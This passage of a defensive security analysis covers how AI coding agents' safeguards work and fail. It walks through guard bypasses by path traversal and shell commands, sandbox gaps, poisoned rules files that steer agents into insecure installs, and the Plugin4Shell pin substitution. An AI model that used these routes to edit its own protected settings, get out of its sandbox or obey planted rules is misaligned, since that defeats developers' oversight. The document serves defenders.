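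Microsoft fixed the flaw rated moderate, CVE-2025-62449, by validating the file paths that the model passes to the editing tools. The advisory doesn't describe the attack, but Microsoft classifies it in its vulnerability record as path traversal, in which a path includes steps up and down the folder tree so that it appears to name one place but leads to another. If the guard compares only the text of the path with its patterns, it may find no match, even though the operating system opens a protected file. Cursor had a similar problem on Windows (CVE-2025-64108), where alternative spellings of a protected file's path could get past its check.

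The flaw rated high was that the guard did not treat creating a sensitive file like changing an existing one, which Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker could have targeted a project that had no settings file yet, as in the Cursor flaw fixed in version 1.3.9. The Copilot flaw is probably CVE-2025-62453, which Microsoft describes as a bypass of the same protections. An attacker could exploit it by placing a malicious file in a repository and waiting for the user to ask Copilot to review the file.

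Developers should check that they have version 0.32.5 or later. The advisory on paths also lists 0.32.0 as patched, but this must be an error because 0.32.0 is in the affected range.

### What can still get past the guard?

According to the current documentation, the guard applies only to supported editing tools and doesn't stop the agent from reading a file. A rule that protects .env from changes therefore doesn't keep its passwords out of the model's context.

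Commands can also change protected files. VS Code tries to detect when a command will write to a file, but by default it requires approval only for detected writes outside the workspace. The project's settings are inside the workspace, so whether the developer is asked for approval depends on the rules for that command, which she may have relaxed.

In a Copilot session, an edit can also get past the guard without a prompt if "Allow all" or global auto-approval is on, or if that exact file has a saved approval. Sessions in a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, always use "Allow all". The agent's edits go into that copy instead of the developer's open folder, but a worktree doesn't restrict the agent's access to the rest of the machine.

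Microsoft has since made another protection depend on the guard. Many JavaScript projects define short commands, called npm scripts, in a file named package.json. According to Microsoft's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* release notes, the agent can run these scripts without asking if the developer has enabled auto-approval for terminal commands. Microsoft reasons that the developer has already trusted the workspace and that VS Code protects package.json from the agent's edits.

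The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the guard doesn't apply if the agent changes package.json with a command instead of an editing tool. The new script may then run without a prompt. The agent may also be able to change what a script does by editing other files in the project, as with approved build commands.

### What other agents protect

Other agents protect different files, partly because some apply the protection to edits and others to commands.

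| Product | Protected files | What the protection applies to |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, as released in 2025 | Common system folders, dotfiles and files outside the workspace | Editing tools |
| Snowflake's agent | Settings in .vscode, everything in .git, package.json, .env, workspace files and several kinds of build file | File edits |
| Zed | Git's own files | Sandboxed commands, even if they can write anywhere else |
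| Claude Code | Git's hooks and configuration, when the agent works in a linked worktree | Sandboxed commands |

The most specific list is in *Permission modes*, from the data software company Snowflake. It covers files that can make an editor or build tool run a program, including the workspace files that VS Code's dotfile rule would have missed. If two patterns match the same file, the last one applies, so a user who adds a broad approval at the end of the list could cancel the protections above it.

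Zed and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* both focus on Git's files because Git can run programs too. Git hooks are scripts that run at events such as a commit, and Git's configuration can specify other programs to start. An agent that could edit these files could run code the next time the developer used Git.

Claude Code also restricts writes to the folder that holds its own settings, including writes by commands, so it has to work out from a command's text which files the command will change. Corgea's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25723, in which that check missed a certain combination of commands. The attack worked only if the developer had turned on the mode that accepts edits automatically.

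### Is it safer to list forbidden files or permitted ones?

Most of these guards list the files that an agent may not change freely. The alternative is to list the files it may change and ask about everything else. Let *D* be the set of files that could do harm if the agent changed them, *F* the forbidden list and *P* the permitted list. The dangerous files that the agent can change without asking are:

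- *D* \ *F* with a forbidden list, meaning every dangerous file that nobody listed
- *D* ∩ *P* with a permitted list, meaning every dangerous file that somebody allowed

The difference matters most when *D* grows. If an extension introduces a configuration file that can start a program, a forbidden list leaves the file open until someone adds it to the list, while a permitted list protects it from the start unless it is in a folder that the agent may already edit. Session-start hooks are a recent dangerous setting that an older forbidden list might not cover.

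Allowlists are less convenient because an agent that sets up a project has to create and change configuration files, so the developer would see more prompts and might stop reading them. A reasonable compromise is to automatically approve edits in the source and test folders and ask the developer about the rest. VS Code's setting appears to allow this, since its patterns can approve edits as well as require confirmation.

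A permitted list also has to identify files correctly. *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in how Claude Code kept the agent inside the working folder. The program checked whether a path began with the same characters as the permitted one, instead of comparing the real locations. A check like that could extend permission for a folder called "shop" to a neighbouring folder called "shop-private". Both kinds of list therefore depend on path checks like the one Microsoft had to add in November 2025.

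### What can an organisation lock?

A developer can weaken a safeguard by changing her settings, and so can an agent that manages to edit them. Managed settings override both kinds of change. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* explains that a policy takes precedence over default, user and workspace settings. If an organisation forbids global auto-approval, a malicious edit can still change the project's settings file, but VS Code won't apply the new value.

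On 1 July, GitHub introduced a shared settings file for Copilot in VS Code and on the command line (*Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*, 2026). Copilot downloads the file when the user signs in and refreshes it every hour. A week later, GitHub (2026) let organisations put the same settings directly on developers' machines, so they apply however a developer signs in.

According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, an organisation can:

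- disable "Allow all" and the mode in which a model approves actions
- stop VS Code from applying approvals that a developer saved earlier
- limit which MCP servers developers can install and run
- allow hooks only from sources the organisation manages
- block a project's own skills, instructions and MCP servers
- require a minimum level of sandboxing

The rules for MCP servers can match a server's name, its web address or the command that starts it. Microsoft prefers the address or the command, because whoever writes the configuration chooses the name. A rule that permitted the name "linter" would let TrustFall's malicious server run. A command rule must match the whole command, and VS Code checks the command again after filling in any variables. A project can't add servers to the organisation's list.

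#### Which source wins?

If the same Copilot setting comes from several places, VS Code uses this order:

1. settings from the organisation's device management software
2. settings from GitHub's server
3. a managed file on the machine
4. the user's own settings

For most settings, the highest source in the list takes precedence, but VS Code combines permission rules so that the most restrictive one applies. An organisation can also give teams different values, but teams can change only the settings that the organisation has marked as overridable (GitHub, 2026).

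By contrast, if an organisation delivers policies in more than one way, Claude Code uses one source by default and ignores the others. An administrator who adds a second policy might therefore believe it is in force when it isn't.

Claude Code uses the value in the organisation's managed settings for on-off options, such as whether the sandbox is enabled. It combines lists from every level, including the project's settings. Anthropic lets organisations lock the lists of readable folders and permitted websites, but as of June 2026 it offered no lock for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. A project could therefore probably exempt a command from the organisation's sandbox, though Claude Code's permission rules should still apply to it.

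#### What managed settings leave open

Managed settings work only in an agent program that enforces them. When an organisation applies managed Copilot settings, VS Code disables its Claude and Codex agents by default because those agents can't enforce the settings. Since version 1.147, an administrator can allow them, but they run without Copilot's managed controls on permissions, sandboxing, MCP servers and plugins. An older agent program in VS Code, which Microsoft plans to remove by February 2027, also can't enforce the managed sandbox and permission rules.

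Even in a supported program, a setting may do less than an administrator expects. In a Copilot session, marking a tool as ineligible for auto-approval removes "Allow all" for the session, but it doesn't make VS Code ask about every use of the tool. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to test a policy by trying a harmless action that it should block.

An organisation can add its own hooks to check what the agent does, but these hooks run outside the sandbox. If a hook starts a script stored in the project, anyone who can edit the project, possibly including the agent, can also run code outside the sandbox. If a hook takes too long to respond, the agent's action goes ahead.

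Managed settings also don't solve the problem of permitted commands that run whatever is in the project's files.

### What does a sandbox cover?

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, even after the command has been approved. Suppose the agent installs a package whose installation script tries to change a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The approval prompt showed only an ordinary installation, but the operating system can still block the change because the sandbox's limits apply to the command and every process it starts.

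In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview of local sandboxes for Copilot that at first isolated only shell commands. According to VS Code's documentation, the sandbox in current Copilot sessions can also be configured to cover MCP servers and some other helper programs. Claude Code's sandbox covers only commands run in the Bash shell and the processes they start. Zed restricts its terminal and web-fetching tools but not its other tools.

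Claude Code's and Copilot's sandboxes have different defaults for reading files and using the network. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder but can read almost the whole disk, including login keys and cloud credentials. They can't contact any website until the developer or a setting allows it. Copilot's sandbox limits which files a command can read but allows outgoing connections by default, so a command could still send out secrets stored in the project. A safer configuration would restrict both file reading and network access.

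Data can still leak when a sandbox restricts network access. Claude Code checks the name of the site a command contacts, but it doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. If a permitted site accepts uploads, a command can send data there. According to GitHub, Copilot's default sandbox policy allows common tasks such as pushing a branch or creating a pull request, and either could carry stolen text out of the project.

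#### Actions outside the sandbox

In VS Code, Claude Code and Zed, the built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the command sandbox and rely on the agent program's own permission checks. A sandbox therefore would not have stopped the GhostApproval attack. It also would not stop IDEsaster's program-path and schema attacks, because the base IDE runs outside the sandbox too.

A sandbox can remove an approval prompt that would have protected a settings file. In Claude Code's automatic mode, sandboxed commands can change files in the working folder without approval, even if an editing tool would have needed approval for the same change. Copilot can also approve sandboxed commands before it checks the developer's command rules. If the sandbox allows writes to the project's settings, an attacker could change them from inside the sandbox and have the editor act on the new settings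 outside it. To prevent this, the sandbox has to deny writes to those files specifically, as Zed's does for Git's own files.

#### When the sandbox doesn't start

If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, perhaps because a required program is missing, it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An organisation can make it stop instead. Kilo, another coding agent, blocks the affected tool in the same situation.

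Claude Code also lets the model retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. The retry goes through the normal permission process, so the protection again depends on the developer reading an approval prompt. Administrators can turn this option off, but some tools may then stop working.

### Marzouk's recommended controls

Marzouk recommends giving agents narrow tools, limiting outgoing traffic and designing products on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent.

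A narrow tool can do only what a task needs. For example, an editing tool with a built-in list of permitted folders, limited to source and tests, couldn't change the program path in the project's settings. The same limit would have to apply to commands, because an agent with unrestricted access to the terminal could make the change there.

Limits on outgoing traffic would need to cover the whole editor to stop the schema attack. VS Code lets organisations restrict the sites that the agent's web tools and the built-in browser can reach, but Microsoft doesn't mention schema downloads in its description of this filter. A firewall outside the editor could block the request, whichever feature made it.

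A designer can assume that the agent is compromised and that an attacker chooses every tool call, then look at what those calls could do. Under this assumption, a settings file that the agent can edit is no safer than one that came from the attacker, so the editor shouldn't start a program named in it without checking. This approach is demanding, because a coding agent is useful largely because it can freely write files and run commands. But the designer doesn't have to estimate how often a model will follow planted text, a rate that varies widely between models and tests.

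On the podcast Resilient Cyber, Marzouk named isolation in a container or virtual machine as the most important control, followed by secure defaults that are hard to override, and then monitoring and control of agents across an organisation. A virtual machine can hold the editor, the agent and everything they start, so it also limits the editor features that a command sandbox misses. A container gives similar protection only if the editor's own processes run inside it and it has little access to the main machine. In either case, an attacker can still steal any secrets the developer puts inside if the network allows it.

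### Which defence stops which attack?

The table includes the trust and approval prompts as well as the controls described here. It assumes that each defence works as designed.

| Defence | Attacks it can stop | Attacks that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace trust | Hooks, tasks and MCP servers in a stranger's project, if the developer declines to trust it | The same attacks once she accepts; settings that the agent changes later |
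| Approval prompts | A harmful command or edit, if the prompt is accurate and she rejects it | Harm hidden inside a normal script; programs and downloads that the editor starts |
| Sensitive-file guard | Edits that turn off approval, change a program path or add a hook | Files already in the repository; changes made by commands; schema leaks through an ordinary JSON file |
| Managed settings | Project settings that turn on auto-approval; MCP servers and hooks that the organisation hasn't allowed | Agents that don't enforce the settings; harmful use of a permitted tool |
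| Command sandbox | Commands that change files outside the project or contact blocked sites | Built-in editing tools; programs that the editor starts; scripts in local web pages |
| Limits on all outgoing traffic | Schema leaks and other theft through blocked sites | Damage to local files; theft through permitted sites |
| Virtual machine around the whole editor | Attacks that try to reach the rest of the computer | Theft of secrets inside the machine; damage to the project |

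None of these defences reliably stops a poisoned rules file from leading the agent to write insecure code, because the agent's edit looks ordinary. An organisation can block project instructions, but its developers would then lose the useful ones too.

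## Should rules files be treated as sensitive files?

In the example from VS Code's documentation, an agent must ask before it changes the project's settings but can edit AGENTS.md as freely as source code. The case for guarding rules files too has five premises:

1. The agent program loads rules files automatically.
2. Their text carries more authority than text in ordinary files.
3. The text stays in force in later sessions until someone removes it.
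4. It spreads to everyone who clones or copies the repository.
5. People seldom review it as carefully as code.

If all five are true, one edit can influence many developers' agents for months before anyone notices.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise has the best support. Microsoft's *Customize agents for your workflow* describes project instructions as "loaded automatically for matching files or every request". But according to GitHub, VS Code's support for AGENTS.md files outside the workspace's top folder is off by default, so a file planted inside a dependency may never load.

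Agent programs rank rules files highly, as the second premise claims. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* ranks five kinds of instructions. Instructions the developer attaches to the conversation come first, followed by rules for particular paths, Copilot's own repository-wide file, and AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Instructions from the developer's organisation come last, so a rule in a cloned repository can override one from the developer's employer. It is less clear that models follow rules files more often than other text. Attacks through the rules file worked far more often than attacks through other text against Codex, but not against Claude Code.

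For the third premise, Gadgil and colleagues compare a poisoned web page to reflected cross-site scripting and a poisoned rules file to stored cross-site scripting. In both forms, an attacker gets a website to deliver malicious code to its visitors. Reflected code affects only a visitor whose own request carries it, whereas the website saves stored code and sends it to everyone who comes later. In their tests, the instruction to install a vulnerable package was still in the workspace after three sessions in every trial, with all four models. The rule that exposed a private key was less durable. GPT-5.5 removed it in eight of ten trials, although both Claude models always left it in place.

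A rules file written for one product can also affect another, which strengthens the fourth premise. Since August 2025, Copilot's background agent has read rules files written for other agents as well as its own, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025).

The fifth premise is the weakest. Check Point's researchers observed that reviewers treat configuration files as metadata, and the Rules File Backdoor attack showed that a reviewer can miss hidden text, but neither piece of research measured how often reviewers miss a bad rule.

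### How a small risk adds up

One objection to comparing rules files with settings files is that a settings file works every time, whereas a model may ignore a rule. But a poisoned rule stays in place across sessions, which narrows this gap. Even with a 5% chance of success per session, it has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent sessions.

The figures of 5% and 20 are invented, and the sessions wouldn't be independent. The agent program loads identical text each time, often for the same model in the same project, so a model that rejected the rule yesterday will probably reject it today. The table shows how much this dependence matters. In every row, the average chance of success in a developer's first session is 5%.

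| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 20 sessions |
|---|---|
| Every session is independent | 64% |
| Half of developers use a model with a 10% rate, and the other half use one that always resists | 44% |
| The attack always works for one developer in 20 and never for the others | 5% |
| The model deletes the rule in 20% of sessions, which ends the attack | 20% |
| Sessions are independent, but a reviewer removes the rule after five | 23% |

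Assuming that sessions are independent can also underestimate the risk. Suppose a developer runs 19 sessions with a model that never follows the rule and one with a cheaper model that follows it 80% of the time. Her average rate is 4% per session, which would give a 56% chance of the rule being followed at least once in 20 independent sessions, but her actual risk is 80%.

The last row of the table shows that if a reviewer finds and removes a bad rule after only five sessions, the risk falls by almost two-thirds, even though the model is no more resistant. A team therefore needs more than approval prompts for the agent's edits.

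### What sensitive treatment would require

Requiring confirmation when an agent edits a rules file would not cover changes that come from colleagues, packages or imported files. Together, the six requirements in the table would cover most of these routes.

| Requirement | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer confirms an agent's edits to rules files | VS Code lets her require confirmation for any file pattern | The 2025 default covered dotfiles, and AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are not dotfiles |
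| A code owner approves changes to the shared copy | GitHub lets a team name owners for particular files and require their approval | The team has to set this up, and it doesn't cover files on one developer's machine |
| The product shows which rules it loaded | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot each offer a way to check | The developer has to go and look |
| The developer consents again after a change | VS Code can ask again when the configuration of some MCP servers changes | Trust in a folder survives changes to its rules files |
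| A program checks for hidden text | GitHub's website warns about hidden characters, VS Code displays them, and Claude Code removes most HTML comments | A warning or display doesn't stop an agent from loading the characters |
| Imported rules come from a verified version | Copilot CLI limits where imports can come from, and Claude Code asks before a project's first import from outside | Cursor can import rules from another repository, whose owner may later change them |

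A team could already get the first of these from VS Code's editing guard by adding the right patterns. But the list would have to be long, covering each product's file names, the override file that takes priority over AGENTS.md in Codex, and the path-specific files that take priority over it in Copilot. If the guard covered only AGENTS.md, an attacker could add a file with higher priority.

Imports make the list longer. According to GitHub, a rules file for Copilot CLI can include other files, and those can include more. The included files must be inside the repository or, for a developer's local instructions, in the folder that holds those instructions. This keeps a project from importing a file from elsewhere on the disk, but any file in the repository can become part of the rules. Because the agent program loads the instruction files itself, it could protect all of them automatically and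 use name patterns only for new files.

Renewed consent would need more work from vendors. An agent program could handle later changes to rules files like this:

1. When the developer first accepts the rules, the program computes a hash of each file, including imported ones. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
2. It saves the hashes outside the project, where the agent can't edit them.
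3. At the start of each session, it computes the hashes again and loads the rules without a prompt if nothing has changed.
4. If something has changed, it shows her the new lines with any hidden characters visible, and leaves them out of the context until she accepts them.

This would reveal a rules file that a malicious package had written. A guard on the agent's edits would miss that file, because the package writes it without using the agent.

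### Why a pinned version needs checking

Teams that import rules could pin them, which means accepting only one specified version. Coding agents already do this for plugins, which bundle skills, hooks or MCP servers. A marketplace reviews a plugin and pins it to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one snapshot of its code.

In September 2026, researchers at Air Security disclosed a way around this protection, which they named Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they had received. Git allows a branch name that looks like a commit hash, and it can check out that branch instead of the snapshot. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use such a branch to substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the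 pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result. The fix is a single check after the download that compares the snapshot on disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

The attack could also reach plugins that were already installed. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could arrive when the marketplace pinned a newer version. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 21 September, and Google chose not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

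GitHub replied that its own platform blocks branch names that imitate commit hashes. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Air Security has an interest in publicising the flaw because it sells products that it says protected its customers, but the two vendors' fixes support its account.

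A program that verifies its pin may still load files that the pin doesn't cover. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration named one fixed release. The program that launched it ignored the project's list of exact dependency versions and fetched the current versions instead. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed. A pinned rules file would have the same weakness if it imported a file that the pin didn't cover.

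James Lagermann of the security company Corelight, who found the problem, also tested a remedy. His company installed five servers from lists that included a hash for every dependency. Over two weeks, the servers started 457 times and none of their packages changed. But when the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already out of date, and some of those affected security. Freezing a set of rules should cause fewer problems, since most rules are about conventions, but a frozen rule that names a package version could keep a project on a vulnerable version.

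### Objections to guarding rules files

#### A README can carry an injection too

In tests by Day and colleagues, attacks through a README worked in up to 44% of sessions. A README also persists and spreads with the repository, so the third and fourth premises apply to it as much as to a rules file.

The best reply is that a rules file can change how the model treats everything else in the project. The benign AGENTS.md that Day and colleagues tested had this effect. In 17% of sessions, the model cited the file's "security policy" in its reasoning before refusing to run the planted script. A hostile rules file could instead describe such scripts as required. A rules file also reaches the model during tasks that give the agent no reason to open the README.

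The objection still limits what a guard can achieve, because protecting AGENTS.md does not stop attacks through a README. If a project's CLAUDE.md imports its README, the README needs the same protection. The objection also means the case for treating rules files differently from READMEs depends on rules files being loaded automatically and carrying more authority, and the evidence that models obey them more readily is mixed.

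#### Agents usefully maintain these files

Microsoft recommends project instructions to developers who keep repeating the same commands and conventions, and an agent that has just learned a convention is well placed to record it. Agents can also remove bad rules. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 deleted the planted credit card rule in four of ten trials. Requiring confirmation for every edit would delay such repairs until the developer responded.

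But GPT-5.2 used the same freedom to copy an attacker's package instruction into AGENTS.md. A program can't easily tell good edits from bad ones. Even a rule that let agents delete text but not add it would let an attacker remove a project's security instructions. Requiring confirmation keeps most of the benefit, because the agent can still write the new rule. The agent could also collect its proposed changes and show them together at the end of the task.

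In an unattended run, nobody can confirm an edit to a rules file, so the agent would have to propose it in a pull request. The objection to requiring approval is strongest for automatic memory, because an agent that saves notes throughout its work would lose much of its convenience if each note needed approval. It may be better to record where each statement in those notes came from and give them less authority than rules the developer wrote.

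#### More prompts lead to careless approval

If rules files rarely change, asking developers to confirm edits to them would add few prompts to the many they already see. A team worried about fatigue could offset these by removing prompts for less important actions.

Malicious changes to a rules file can be harder for a developer to judge than dangerous commands. An approval prompt for a command usually shows one line, and she may recognise the danger. But a malicious rule can look like an ordinary convention, such as a preferred package version, and reading it more slowly wouldn't necessarily help. Code-owner review is better suited to these changes because it doesn't interrupt anyone's task and the reviewer probably knows the project's real conventions.

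The objection is strongest against renewed consent in a busy repository, where each developer might have to approve every colleague's change to the rules. The agent program could skip the prompt for a version that a code owner had approved, but to avoid repeating the mistake behind Plugin4Shell, it would have to verify that the file on disk was the approved version.

#### A trusted repository needs no second check

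This objection is largely right for a stranger's repository. Once the developer trusts the folder, its hooks and MCP servers can run the attacker's code without involving the model. An attacker who controls the whole repository therefore has little need for a rules file, and guarding that file would give the developer little extra protection.

The case for treating rules files as sensitive is stronger when the developer was right to trust the project, because her decision can't have covered files added later, such as the startup files that Mini Shai-Hulud planted. An attacker who can only file a bug report has to persuade the agent to edit the rules, and a confirmation prompt would give the developer a chance to stop the edit.

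This protection is therefore most useful in projects that deserve trust. It should check for changes made to the rules since the version the user accepted.

### Why an honest rules file is still a weak defence

Protecting a rules file from attackers doesn't make the security rules in it effective. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied the rules developers write in CLAUDE.md and asked how many Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control. Such a control blocks an action or asks the developer about it, whatever the model decides.

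The study began with 481 public CLAUDE.md files that Yan found through a GitHub search in August 2026. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model then assessed whether ignoring each one could harm security or privacy, and whether Claude Code's documented controls could apply it without extra code. The model classified 870 as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6%.

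Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 segments without seeing the model's answers. They found that the model had overcounted enforceable rules, often because a control could block the command a rule mentioned but couldn't express the rest of the rule. Under the strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions and who must give approval. An estimated 4.4% of the security rules met this standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. One practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3%. The table gives some of Yan's examples.

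| Rule | Is there a matching control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Don't run a certain command that handles credentials | Yes | A permission rule can block the command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | A permission rule can ask the developer each time |
| Publish a package only when making a release | No | The control can't tell whether a release is under way |
| Never commit secrets | No | Permission rules check commands and paths, not file contents |
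| The backend may read a certain value but never write it | No | A rule about file paths can't express this |
| Only calls to the language model may leave the network | No | A list of permitted sites can't express this |

Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because a developer who writes a rule there gets no feedback about whether anything will enforce it. With code, a compiler error or a failed test can reveal a mistake. A rule that nothing enforces looks the same as one that a control could enforce, and the wording doesn't help to tell them apart. The classifier found matches for 23% of the rules with "never" and 19% of those with "do not", though both figures have wide uncertainty.

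Hooks or secret scanners may already enforce some of the 95.6% of rules. Yan excluded hooks because they need code or rely on a model's judgement. The extraction method also missed about a third of the security rules in a separate check of 50 files. More than half of the repositories had no stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), so the results may differ for large, established projects. In a second collection of files, the classifier found matches for 25.1% of the rules, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

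The study didn't test whether Claude obeys the rules, and written instructions can influence a model. Yan cites earlier work in which agents never acted outside their task when a sentence defined its scope, but acted outside it 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that sentence. The honest AGENTS.md that Day and colleagues tested also helped, though the attack still worked in about one session in ten.

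A model that follows rules only some of the time helps attackers more than defenders, because a malicious rule may need to work only once. If a model follows a legitimate rule 95% of the time, it has a 64% chance of breaking that rule at least once in 20 relevant sessions, by the same calculation that gave the attacker a 64% chance. This figure also assumes that the sessions are independent, which may not be true.

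A developer should therefore use a permission rule or a sandbox for any restriction that either can enforce, and keep the sentence in CLAUDE.md as an explanation. These controls still need testing, since Yan cites a finding that the lists of forbidden commands shipped with agents are 69.0% to 98.6% fragile.

Yan proposes that agent platforms show whether a control backs each rule, mark rules without one as advice, record when a rule would have applied, and help developers turn prose into checks they can review. Marking unenforced rules as advice looks like the easiest of these, since the platform only has to compare each rule with the platform's controls. However, Yan's classifier shows that a model doing this could overstate the protection. Recording when a rule would have applied is harder. To record a breach of "never commit secrets", for example, the program would have to recognise a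 secret in a file, which Claude Code's built-in permission rules can't do.
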